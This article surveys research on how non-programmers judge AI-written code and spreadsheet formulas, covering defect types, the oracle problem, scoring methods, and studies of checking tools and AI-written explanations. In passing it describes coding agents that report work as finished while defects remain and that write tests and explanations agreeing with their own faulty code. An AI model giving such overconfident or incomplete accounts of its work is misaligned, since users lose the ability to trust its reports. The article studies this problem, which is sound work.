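# How non-programmers judge the correctness of AI-written code they cannot read

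## What a person can check without reading code

People who never learned to program now get working software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language. In February 2025, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* for one form of this practice, accepting AI-written code with little inspection. Collins Dictionary made it the Word of the Year for 2025. The term now covers nearly any software development through conversation with AI, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). Professionals work this way in their code editors, while non-programmers (people with no training or professional experience in writing code) build whole applications on conversational platforms such as Bolt and Replit.

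*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) uses a working definition in which a strict vibe coder reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects the program mainly by how it behaves. How much a person can catch this way depends on what has gone wrong and where the problem would show.

### One request, from prompt to result

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human intervention. Suppose the manager of a small wholesaler keeps a file of orders, with a date, region, amount and status for each, and asks a coding agent for a page showing total sales by region for each month, excluding cancelled orders. In *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, Feldman and Anderson (2024) divide such an exchange into deciding what one wants, putting it into words, reviewing the code, and then revising the prompt or editing the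 code.

The one-sentence prompt looks clear to the manager, but it leaves questions open, such as whether an order placed on 30 March and paid for on 4 April counts as a March sale. The agent has to decide, and may do so without asking.

Next comes the code, perhaps a few hundred lines of it, most of which draws the page. The part that computes the totals could be as short as this:

```
orders["month"] = orders["date"].dt.to_period("M")
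kept = orders[orders["status"] != "cancelled"]
totals = kept.groupby(["region", "month"])["amount"].sum()
```

The code labels each order with its month and year, drops the cancelled orders and adds up the rest. It also leaves out every order whose region is blank, though no line of the code shows this. Pandas, the common library the code uses to handle tables, omits those orders by default unless the programmer sets an option to keep them.

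The manager could open the code but would learn little from it. On screen, the manager sees a table (for example, 48,210 for North in March), perhaps a chart, a paragraph on how the page works and a cheerful note that the work is finished.

### What can go wrong, and where it would show

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, distinguish implementation errors, where code does not do what its stated method says, from approach errors, where code follows its stated method but the method is wrong for the purpose. Someone who knows the business might catch an approach error from a plain-language explanation. Implementation errors do not appear in the explanation, so Virk and Liu treat eliminating them as a precondition for non-programmers using AI-written code.

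An omitted requirement is something the person asked for that the program does not do. A silent failure is a defect that leaves the program running and looking normal. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop page that displays "Discount applied!" without changing the total. Security flaws let outsiders see or do things they should not. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues for counting them separately from ordinary defects, because code can pass all its tests and still be open to attack.

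These labels overlap. "Implementation" and "approach" locate the mistake, while "silent" describes how it looks from outside, so one defect can carry two of the names. On the sales page they might look like this:

| Defect | Example | Could the output ever show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation error | The explanation promises a total for each month of each year. The code groups by the name of the month alone, so March 2025 and March 2026 land in one sum. | Yes, as a March figure roughly twice too high, but only once the file holds two Marches. |
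| Approach error | The page counts sales by order date, as its explanation states. The company counts a sale when the customer pays. | Only beside a figure from the company's own accounts. |
| Omitted requirement | No line of the code removes the cancelled orders. | Yes, as totals that are too high, perhaps by too little to notice. |
| Silent failure | The manager uploads April's orders and the page displays "Updated", but the totals still come from the old file. | Only if the manager looks for a change that April's orders should have made. |
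| Security flaw | The page has no password, and anyone who finds its address can download the customer file. | No. Every total is right. |

A check covers only the data available at the time. When code combines March figures from different years, every cell is still correct during the company's first year, so the manager looks the page over and finds nothing wrong. The following March, the figures become wrong even though nobody has changed the code.

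*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) lists the ways a generated program can fail: it may not compile (the computer cannot turn it into something that runs), it may crash, it may produce wrong output, or it may use too much time or memory. Anyone can see a crash, but coding agents run their own code and fix what crashes before handing it over. Virk and Liu prepared their test material the same way, having the model rewrite its code until it ran without errors. Because this process removes the faults a non-programmer could have spotted, the fact that a program runs is weaker evidence that it is correct than it would be if nobody had run it before.

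### The signals people use instead

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes two main ways to validate code: running it, and reading it while mentally simulating what it will do. A non-programmer can only run the code and use whatever the AI system supplies with it. A signal here means anything other than the code itself that a person uses to judge whether the code is right. Seven such signals come up repeatedly.

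- Results on screen. Designers of natural-language programming tools have favoured maps, charts and web pages, presuming that non-experts can judge such programs from the output alone, as *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) points out.
- Explanations of the method in ordinary language. These can bring an approach error to light before anyone has compared a single number.
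- Tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare what comes out with an expected answer. The user typically sees a row of passes.
- Stated confidence, such as a flat assurance that the totals are now correct.
- Code style. People who cannot follow code can still see its length, its neatness and its comments.
- The appearance of the app. A clean layout is good evidence that the layout works.
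- The work report, a coding agent's own account of what it changed, checked and finished.

The system that wrote the code usually also writes the explanations, assurances and work reports, and often the tests. If it misunderstood what a manager meant by "sales", all of these can be wrong in the same way and still agree with each other. When they all come from that system, a manager who reads the explanation, sees the tests pass and notes the confident summary has not checked the code against an independent source.

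### The oracle problem

The manager lacks what software testers call a test oracle, a source of correct answers to compare with a program's output. The difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. It covers formal specifications, answers derived from documents or older versions, and "implicit" oracles, which need no special knowledge because they catch only obvious faults such as crashes. When all of these fall short, a person who knows the informal expectations of the field has to serve as the oracle.

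The manager can check the sales page against figures that don't come from the program. The manager can compare the page's February figures with the accountant's report. One region may also have had only eight orders in a month, few enough to add up on a calculator and compare with the page's total.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle, which decides whether a test passes, or acted as one. It groups the studies by what justifies the verdict. An oracle taken from the existing code accepts whatever that code does now, so it will catch a later change but miss a bug already there. If the agent reads its own code to work out what the March total should be, the test will expect the two Marches added together, and the faulty code will pass. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, describes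 a real case in which a test kept passing despite a faulty multiplication instruction, because the test wrote and read its data with the same wrong formula.

Asking the same model to write the program several times and taking the majority answer is only a small improvement. Mughal and Bilal rank this kind of consensus below a comparison among existing programs, which they rank below a program someone else developed independently. They base the ranking on an argument about independence, not on measured error rates.

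The manager can also make partial checks without knowing the right answer in advance. The regional totals for March should add up to the total of all uncancelled March orders, which the manager can get from a spreadsheet. Deleting one order of 500 should lower one cell of the table by 500. The addition check would expose the orders with a blank region, since they are in the file and not in the table. But it would not catch the wrong date rule, because both totals use the order date.

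### How studies score judgement

To measure how well people judge programs, researchers must know which programs are defective before showing them to anyone. They can then count how often people accept correct programs and how often they accept defective ones. Accepting a defective program is called a false acceptance.

Neither share means much alone. Someone who rejects everything never commits a false acceptance, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test which scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". The remedy there is signal detection theory, which combines the two shares into one measure of sensitivity, usually written d′:

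d′ = z(share of defective programs rejected) − z(share of correct programs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A judge who rejects 50% of defective programs and 20% of correct ones scores 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84, and a judge who guesses scores 0. Another measure, the criterion, shows whether the judge tends to accept or reject programs when unsure.

Many studies also ask people how confident they are. Outside the laboratory, people have only their confidence to go on when deciding whether to ask for help, and it is no guide if they feel equally sure when right and when wrong. For example, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge statements that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written about code, and reported 74% accuracy on the correct statements and 49% on the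 incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases.

What a user most wants to know is how likely a program is to be defective once they have accepted it. That takes one more quantity, the share of all programs that are defective. Call it d, and let f be the share of defective programs accepted and c the share of correct programs accepted. Then:

chance that an accepted program is defective = (d × f) / (d × f + (1 − d) × c)

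In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 programs, 200 are defective (d = 20%). A judge who accepts half of the defective programs and 80% of the correct ones accepts 100 defective and 640 correct programs, so the chance that an accepted program is defective is about 13.5% (100 out of 740). If a better model produces only 20 defective programs per 1,000, the same judge accepts 10 defective and 784 correct programs, and the chance falls to about 1.3%.

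The judge is equally accurate in both cases. Checking multiplies the odds of a defect by f/c, here 0.625, so the difference in the results comes from the model. With the weaker model, a far better judge who accepted only 10% of defective programs would still end up with defects in about 3% of accepted programs, which is worse than the mediocre judge's result with the better model. False-acceptance rates from studies of older AI systems therefore need careful interpretation, because they may still describe people's judgment well but be a poor guide to today's risk.

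However, people may miss a larger share of defects as defects become rarer. This happens in visual search, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as stubborn in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A review of research on baggage screening, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of cases contain one than when 50% do. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people labelling data. None of these studies concerned software, but a manager whose last forty pages were fine could easily stop looking. The harm is at least limited, because a person who accepted every program from the better model would end up with 2% defective.

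### Relying too much, and too little

Overreliance is accepting AI output more often than its accuracy justifies. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A manager who doubts the totals from AI-written code but presents them anyway because a meeting starts in ten minutes is relying on them. The opposite failure is underreliance, also called disuse, or algorithm aversion when it comes from distrust of machines.

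*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, judged item by item. In the invented example, the judge accepts 74% of the weaker model's programs when 80% are correct, which looks cautious, yet half of the defective ones get through. With the better model, the judge accepts 79% when 98% are correct, and rejects 196 good programs per 1,000 to stop 10 bad ones. The judge is relying too much and too little at the same time, which the acceptance rate alone would hide.

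### Who is doing the judging

Studies of AI-written code draw on four groups of people, and results from one group do not apply directly to another. The first group is non-programmers. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) uses almost the same definition for the "non-developers" in its survey, and relies on people's own reports of their experience.

End-user programmers write formulas, scripts or queries for their own work. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a teacher who writes a spreadsheet to save time on grading. Feldman and Anderson group people by skill into code writers, who can program unaided, code adaptors, who can alter other people's code, and code runners, who can only run it. A code runner with a faulty program can do little except throw it away and start again.

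Beginning students can read some code, and in experiments they often work on short exercises with known answers. Professionals write, maintain or review code for a living.

Non-programmers will probably miss any implementation error that professionals miss, but they may catch approach errors that professionals don't. A professional can see that the code groups sales by order date, but only someone in the business knows that the company counts them by payment. Studies of non-programmers don't always measure their judgement. Feldman and Anderson recruited 67 undergraduates with no programming experience and judged the code for them, because a student who wrongly accepted a program would have moved on without finishing the task. Their results are therefore about how non-programmers write and revise prompts.

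## Spreadsheet users who check formulas by looking at the results

A spreadsheet always shows its results but shows a formula only when someone selects the cell. Looking at the numbers is therefore the obvious way to check a formula, and end-user programmers did this for decades before AI wrote formulas for them. Studies from that period show that people miss many spreadsheet errors even when they are looking for them.

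### Errors before AI

Raymond Panko, who reviewed the research on spreadsheet errors in 1998, cited the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand as finding at least one fault in 90% of spreadsheets with more than 150 rows. That figure comes from one firm and includes both minor and serious faults. In one serious case, the University of Toledo had to make sudden budget cuts after a wrong formula inflated its projected revenue by $2.4 million. Panko also studied how confident people are in the spreadsheets they build, and in 2007 he published two experiments on reducing their overconfidence.

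Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, cite the Coopers & Lybrand and Toledo cases and report their own experiment. They planted 42 errors in a workbook with three sheets (payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection). Thirteen people who used spreadsheets in industry, eight of them accountants, and 34 second-year accounting and finance students tried to correct all the errors.

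| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, such as a sum over the wrong range | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry, such as a number typed as text | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Company rule, such as overtime pay for someone not eligible | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical, such as a spelling mistake | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals left about a fifth of the formula errors in place, even though they could read formulas, knew that the workbook contained errors and had no other task. Someone who receives a spreadsheet from an AI system and expects it to be right would probably do worse.

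How many clerical errors people find seems to depend heavily on what they think they are looking for. Most of the professionals considered spelling mistakes irrelevant and ignored them. In an earlier experiment with a very similar workbook, Howe and Simpkin told 228 students that there might be spelling errors, and the students found 66% of them.

The percentages include only errors that people corrected, so they understate how often people noticed an error. For example, one formula pointed to the wrong cell on another sheet. 38% of the professionals corrected it, and another 46% noticed the error but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

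Another formula compared spending with a limit of 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals fixed it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals selected the cell exactly twice, and none of them corrected it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't look hard at the number in it. The cell's output would not have helped them, because it is either "Exceeds Limit" or "Within Limit", and both are believable.

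Among the 44 participants with usable records, those who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and the number inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. Careful people may do more of both. Still, selecting a cell in Excel shows its formula, so this is evidence in favour of opening formulas. It gives little support for only looking over the numbers.

### How people checked formulas written by AI

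GridBook, an early research system from Microsoft, let people type a request in ordinary language into a cell, and a deep-learning parser turned it into a formula. Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *GridBook*, tested it in a laboratory with 20 experienced data analysts, who could see their own sentence, the formula and the result together. Yet even these experienced analysts mostly "eyeballed" the result and did little reading of the formula or systematic testing. The study gives no rate of missed errors.

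Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in a study of TableTalk, a much more capable AI system. This spreadsheet agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, proposes next steps and carries them out in the workbook. Twenty Excel users each built one spreadsheet with TableTalk and another with the version of Microsoft's Excel Copilot it was adapted from, with 15 minutes for each. One task was a gradebook that turned weighted averages into labels, with "Excellent" starting at 95%. The other was a record of client work that charged a 10% higher hourly rate beyond ten hours.

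The participants tested and debugged very little with either assistant. Six other spreadsheet users then compared pairs of the workbooks and found formula errors in those made with both assistants. They preferred the TableTalk workbook in 42 of 60 comparisons, but 14 of their 28 comments about whether its formulas and functions worked were negative. Liang and colleagues conclude that the participants relied too much on AI-written formulas.

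That conclusion is plausible, though the study is a weak test of it. The tasks were deliberately too long for the time allowed and nobody finished, so people may have skipped checks they would have made at work. Some of the complaints were also about missing parts. But the participants had help that users rarely get, because halfway through each task the interviewer showed them a row from a correct solution, which they could compare with their own.

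One participant had asked TableTalk to display "Excellent" for an overall grade of 100%, and the result was wrong. Without opening the formula, the participant kept describing the desired behaviour again. The agent eventually wrote this:

```
=IF(SUM(B2:H2)=100, "Excellent", SUM(B2:H2))
```

The formula adds up a student's raw grades and displays "Excellent" if they come to exactly 100. Otherwise it displays the sum. It leaves out the weights and the 95% threshold that the task required. But the new formula didn't change any of the values in the column, so the participant didn't realise the agent had changed anything.

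### What a look at the results can show

Looking at the results works well when an error affects most of what is on screen. A formula that fails everywhere fills its column with error messages, and a misplaced decimal point makes a rent figure ten times too high. Anyone who knows roughly what the answer should be will notice at once.

Checking a formula by its results works less well when only a few rows are wrong. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Kim, an imaginary data analyst who wants a column of people's initials. Kim asks for the first character of each part of the name, and the AI system returns code that joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. The table has eleven people. The first six sets of initials are correct, but the seventh person, William Smith, has no middle name and gets no initials.

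| Name | First letter | Middle letter | First two joined | Last letter | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Michael Fleming | C | M | CM | F | CMF |
| William Smith | W | missing | missing | S | missing |

The code uses pandas, where joining text to a missing value gives a missing value. Because the middle value is missing, the result loses the W and the S too.

With eleven rows, Kim only has to keep reading. But suppose the table had 5,000 rows and 1% of the people, scattered at random, had no middle name. If a share p of the rows is wrong and someone reads n rows, the chance of meeting at least one wrong row is:

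1 − (1 − p)^n

If the formula fails on 1% of rows, a user who reads 20 rows has an 18% chance of seeing the problem and would need to read about 300 to reach 95%. In the small table, where two people in eleven lack a middle name, reading 20 such rows would reveal the problem 98% of the time. Checking the top of the column is therefore much more reliable in some files than in others. Sorting the column would reveal this error by grouping the blanks together, but wrong initials would still be mixed in with the right ones.

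Mistakes at boundary values are even harder to spot, because the spreadsheet may not yet contain a row that would expose them. Under the overtime rule in the TableTalk study, 11 hours at $100 should cost $1,110. A formula that applied the higher rate to every hour once a job passed ten would charge $1,210, but it would be right for every job of ten hours or less. A gradebook formula that tests for "more than 95" when the rule is "95 or more" is wrong only for a student who scores exactly 95.

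A total is hard to check by looking at it when the user doesn't know what the correct value should be, which is known as the oracle problem. If a sum over 50 similar payments leaves out the last row, the total is about 2% too low, which looks reasonable to someone with only a rough idea of what to expect.

### Why studies disagree about checking by eye

Some studies report that people catch errors by looking over the data, and others that looking makes them overconfident in wrong results. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) points out this disagreement, citing 2024 work by Ken Gu and colleagues on one side and GridBook on the other.

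The difference may come from where people started checking. Gu and colleagues observed 22 professional analysts checking analyses written by AI. The analysts usually began by working out what the AI system had done and turned to the data when something seemed off, so by then they were looking for a particular problem. GridBook's users started with the result and mostly did not look beyond it. Neither group consisted of non-programmers, who would find it hard to work out what the AI had done without help.

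How much users can learn by looking at the result also depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey in which researchers who write code described one occasion when they had used AI and how they had judged the result. Just over half of those who had made a chart said they looked at it, and one described the work as "literally visually validated". Looking is a complete check on whether the code made the bars blue, but a poor check on whether it removed the right rows before drawing them, because a chart of the wrong data can look just as good.

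Of all the accounts, 53% mentioned running the code, 23% inspecting its output and 19% reading the code. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with a known result, 3% using automated tests and 2% asking another person. One researcher had made two small files "for which the answer was easily determined" and run the code on those. A spreadsheet user could do the same for Kim's initials with three invented names, one without a middle name. The user would still be checking by eye, but on rows they had chosen and with answers they already knew.

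The researchers' confidence in their own checking had no detectable connection with the kinds or number of checks they reported. It was higher among those who had more confidence in the AI tool (correlation 0.33) and those who were surer that they could have done the task alone (0.30). The checks were self-reported, and someone who wrote "I ran it" may have done much more. The survey also didn't measure whether the code was correct. The respondents had a median of six years' programming experience, so the figures don't describe beginners. But if confidence among people with that much experience depends more on trust in the tool than on the checks they made, a spreadsheet user's feeling that a column "looks fine" is also weak evidence that the formula is correct.

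For O'Brien and colleagues, whether a check is independent of the exchange with the AI system matters more than whether it is formal.

### Splitting a formula into columns

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses "co-audit" to mean any tool-assisted way of checking what an AI system has produced. Two of its examples are experimental Excel add-ins from Microsoft Research. Both used OpenAI's original Codex model to write Python code, ran it on the user's table and hid the code. They based their descriptions of the code on the code that ran, not on the model's account of it.

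The first, ColDeco, is the tool in Kim's story. It opens beside the new column with a one-sentence description: the first characters of the first, middle and last names, joined together. This seems right to Kim, and in a sense it is, but it doesn't mention people without a middle name.

Kim can then expand the column. ColDeco finds the outermost operation in the code, which joins two pieces of text, and puts each piece in its own "helper column". One holds the first two letters and the other holds the last. Expanding the first helper column splits it into the letters of the first and middle names. The spreadsheet now contains all the intermediate values from the table above, with the failures marked in red. Kim can see that the letters of the first and last names are always right and that the errors start with the middle name. Spreadsheet users already make helper columns by hand to simplify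 complicated formulas.

Helper columns explain a failure, but Kim still has to find the row where it happens. To help with this, ColDeco labels every input, intermediate value and result in a row according to a few simple properties, such as whether it is missing, empty text, true, or a positive number. If a text column has no more than three different entries, each entry gets its own label. ColDeco then groups the rows whose labels all match and displays one row from each group, along with the group's size. Kim's eleven rows form two groups, nine people with initials and two without. With 5,000 rows there would still be two groups, so Kim could easily see the failure even if it were rare.

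The grouping is less helpful with boundary errors. In the gradebook that mistakenly tests for "more than 95" instead of "95 or more", students with 95 and 90 both fail that test and pass the next one down. ColDeco puts them in the same group because the code handles them the same way. It may then display the student with 90, whose grade is correct, so the user may not see the wrong grade for 95.

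Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 spreadsheet users of varying expertise, who judged whether AI-written programs were correct. They report that participants could find faults in the incorrect programs, but their main findings are mostly about usefulness and preference, and don't include a catch rate to compare with the 72% and 58% from 2008. Participants liked having all the features together and especially valued the helper columns, but wanted to know how the tool chose which rows to display.

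To check a formula at a boundary, users need to decide the right answer before they see the formula's result. Thorne and Sarkar (2025), in *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models*, propose a similar approach in which people write tests before asking AI for the code. For the gradebook, one test would be that 95 gives "Excellent". The paper describes a planned experiment with computing students working in Python and has no results.

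### Turning code back into a sentence

The other Microsoft add-in used grounded abstraction matching, a method Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) present in *What It Wants Me To Say*. They designed the method for a problem that comes before checking, when people don't know which phrasings of a request the AI system will interpret as they intend.

It begins like any other request. Gordon and colleagues give the example of someone who types "calculate average monthly sales". The model writes code that divides the sales column by 12, and the add-in runs it. The add-in then translates the code back into ordinary language, as two steps:

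1. Create column monthly_sales_avg
2. Column sales divided by 12

The user can edit these steps and send them back. The new wording has to work as a command as well as an explanation. It should lead the system to do the same thing again, so people learn how to phrase the next request while checking this one.

For some errors, reading a description of the formula in words is a better check than looking at the numbers. If a branch opened in May and the sales column holds its total for the year so far, dividing by 12 is wrong. The resulting average would look believable, but the branch manager might notice the error on reading "divided by 12". The description would not help Kim, because "the first character from Middle Name" is exactly what Kim wanted. To explain why ColDeco goes further, Ferdowsi and colleagues argue that a restated request can confirm that the system understood the user and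 still leave the user unaware of what the code does to the actual data.

In a think-aloud study of 24 people, Liu and colleagues compared the method with general advice on how to write requests. Each person used only one version. Those who saw their requests restated better understood what the system could do, recovered better from its failures, and felt more confident and more in control. These results concern how well people steer the system. Recovery from failure comes closest to catching defects, but people can recover only once they know that something has failed. Greater confidence could even do harm if the number of undetected errors stayed the same.

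Gordon and colleagues also worry that people may come to rely too much on checking tools, which can help them understand a result but don't guarantee that it is correct. They recommend telling users which types of error a tool can handle. For ColDeco, that would mean telling Kim that the row groups are good for finding missing names but poor for finding a misplaced threshold.

### Agents that build the whole workbook

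ColDeco and grounded abstraction matching handled requests for a column or a short calculation. By 2026, agents inside Excel were building entire workbooks. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied one that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their 24 participants used spreadsheets more than once a week and were familiar with formulas. Those who asked for a personal budget from the version of the agent that started work at once got a median of 10.5 tables across two or three sheets. That is a lot to check by eye, and across all tasks participants spent less than nine minutes on average with this version.

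Kumar and colleagues compared it with a "Plan Mode", which has since become part of Excel Copilot. In Plan Mode, the agent reads the workbook, asks about anything unclear and proposes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. It edits nothing until the user approves. Every participant did one task in each mode. Some made a budget and a schedule, while others chose a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

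The agent's questions led people to state their requirements earlier. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and only 14% of their requirements came up after they had seen the agent's edits, compared with 41% when it started work immediately. They also preferred Plan Mode on most measures, particularly for making budgets and schedules. But the finished workbooks had similar contents, and people were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 with a plan and 23 of 24 without).

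These findings don't show whether planning helps people catch wrong formulas. Kumar and colleagues counted requirements, tables, charts and other features, and asked about preferences. The tasks had no single right answer to score against. A plan could expose an approach error, such as a budget that treats an annual bonus as monthly income. It is unlikely to expose an implementation error, because the agent was instructed to leave low-level details out of the plan.

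People also have to read the plan critically, and only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first one they saw. Two edited it directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. Many of the plans may have been fine. Kumar and colleagues also suggest automation bias, the tendency to go along with what an automated system proposes, as an explanation.

Another feature of Plan Mode is more like ColDeco's helper columns. Users could tell the agent to carry out the first few steps and then stop, which let them inspect a smaller piece of work before later steps depended on it. Six of the 24 participants used this feature.

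## Marketing and sales staff who check written explanations of an analysis

A sales forecast or a recommended price, sometimes a single number, gives people much less to look at than a column of spreadsheet results. Someone who can't read the code therefore has to judge the result mainly by the AI system's written explanation of how it was produced. Virk and Liu carried out what is probably the most direct test of how well non-programmers do this. They surveyed people in marketing and sales, and 18 of 26 reported using tools like ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week.

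### Eight analyses with something wrong

The first survey had ten participants from the US and UK. All had a degree, worked in marketing, sales or business development, and used marketing data for decisions at least once a month. None had programmed or done data science professionally.

Participants read eight requests about the same 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for an imaginary TV company, along with answers from Llama 3.1 70B, an AI model that Meta released in 2024. Once the model's code ran without crashing, the model described its methods and results in ordinary language. Virk and Liu compared each description with the code and corrected any errors in the description. Participants saw the descriptions but not the code.

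Because the descriptions were faithful, the survey tested only whether people could find approach errors. Participants also had unusual encouragement to look for them. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate each method in their own words, and the three best critics earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

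Virk and Liu found at least one flaw in every answer. They classified the flaws by whether spotting them would take technical knowledge of data science, knowledge of marketing, or only general critical thinking.

| Request | One flaw in the answer | What would help someone spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Add variables that help predict sales | No variable for the delayed effect of marketing | Data science and marketing |
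| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Accuracy given only as a "mean squared error", which is hard to interpret | Data science or critical thinking |
| Set the drivers of sales, within reasonable ranges, to maximise sales | Treats a competitor's online advertising as something the company can set | Marketing |
| Say how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Data science or critical thinking |
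| Explain why weeks with similar marketing had different sales | Concludes that outside factors matter but doesn't discuss any, such as holidays | Data science and marketing |
| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compares sales with the same week's marketing, not earlier weeks' | Data science |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing |
| Say how more promotions or discounts affect sales | Assumes that each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Data science and marketing |

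### One price, and a ceiling on advertising

To answer the question about price, the code should predict sales at many prices between $800 and $1,200, take the highest prediction and compare it with average sales. The AI system made a prediction only for $1,000. Suppose its model would have predicted a 4% increase at $1,000 and a 9% increase at $850. The manager would read "4%" and take it for the best the company could do. Five of the ten participants noticed this problem, which can be seen without knowing statistics because the request was about a range of prices and the answer covered only one.

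When asked to maximise sales, the AI system kept each driver of sales, such as advertising or promotions, between its lowest and highest past values. None of the staff noticed this flaw. If the company had never spent more than $40,000 a week on online advertising, the plan could not recommend $50,000. Virk and Liu point out that spending more than ever before is an intuitive way to sell more, and that noticing the problem takes no technical expertise.

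This may be less of a failure than it looks. The request asked for "reasonable ranges", and a careful reader could think past values were reasonable. A marketing manager who objected to the ceiling would have been right about the business, but removing it would have changed little without a different kind of model. The model chosen in the earlier task was a random forest, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar past cases. With no past week at $50,000, its forecast for that amount would be much the same as for $40,000.

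### What the ten participants noticed

No flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and many came up in only one person's answers. Each participant missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad decision.

Virk and Liu report 79 identified flaws, of which 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing and 40.7% required neither kind of expertise. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the groups overlap, but they don't fit a total of 79. They match 39, 18 and 22 out of 54, which add up to 79, so the survey probably produced 54 flaws with 79 labels between them. With either total, people without technical training made many valid technical criticisms. They weren't necessarily better at these than at marketing criticisms, because there may have been more technical flaws to find.

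The written comments show more clearly what went wrong. In the task about choosing a model, the AI system trained two kinds of model on 80% of the data and compared them on the other 20%. A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies and liked the idea of trying the models on "two different kinds of datasets". But these were two parts of one dataset, and if each row was a week, the test part held only about six rows. A real estate manager wanted to test on more data than the model was trained on, which would usually make the model worse.

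The same answer gave the winning model's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, as about 133,936,095. Its square root, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales. An error of that size would be small for a company with weekly sales of 500,000 but would make the forecast useless for one with sales of 15,000. The explanation gave the reader nothing to compare it with. One chief marketing officer complained about the lack of data or illustrations, saying "we're just supposed to trust the results".

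Most participants also did not mention seasonality when they read the explanation of sales peaks, although people who work in marketing surely know that holidays affect sales.

All eight answers were flawed, so the survey can't show how often these people would have rejected a good one. They missed many flaws even though doubting an answer was never a mistake.

### Numbered steps and alternatives

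Virk and Liu had two hypotheses about why people missed so much. The AI's decisions may have been hard to notice because they were buried in paragraphs. Readers may also have had no alternative in mind, and so didn't realize that the AI had made a decision.

To test these ideas, the researchers recruited 18 more people under the same criteria. Each person read eight answers broken into numbered steps, four of which also listed two alternatives under each step. In the task about choosing a model, for example, the step about mean squared error listed two other measures. One was R-squared, the percentage of the variation in sales that the model explains. Nine people saw each task in each format.

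The numbered steps seemed to help most with the single price. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the alternatives were also shown, only four of nine noticed it.

The groups are so small that gaps as large as those between 8 of 9 and either of the other results would occur about one time in seven even if the format made no difference, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The second survey also used new answers from the AI, so differences in the text may explain part of the improvement over the first survey.

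In choosing a model, testing prices and measuring the effect of promotions, staff did better across all the flaws with the steps alone than with alternatives added. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives in these tasks were technical and possibly overwhelming, while the actual flaws were simpler. For example, R-squared directly addresses the problem with the mean squared error, but it helps only readers who understand why one measure is easier to interpret than the other.

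Showing alternatives worked much better than showing steps alone for adding variables, setting the drivers, comparing similar weeks and explaining peaks. The flaws people found in those tasks were not directly related to the alternatives on the page. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have encouraged people to think harder in general, but call this early evidence. The example flaws in all four tasks involved marketing knowledge, but in two of the three tasks where steps alone did better, they did not. Perhaps seeing that the AI could have done something else prompts people to use their own ideas about their business, but eighteen people are too few to tell.

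People also varied a great deal in whether they recognised an alternative as better than what the AI had done, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task accounted for the difference.

### Why flaws in a readable explanation stay hidden

Later research only partly supports the idea that people miss decisions because they are hard to find in the text. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made while using a computer to answer questions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Clear steps may mostly help people find flaws sooner that they would have found anyway.

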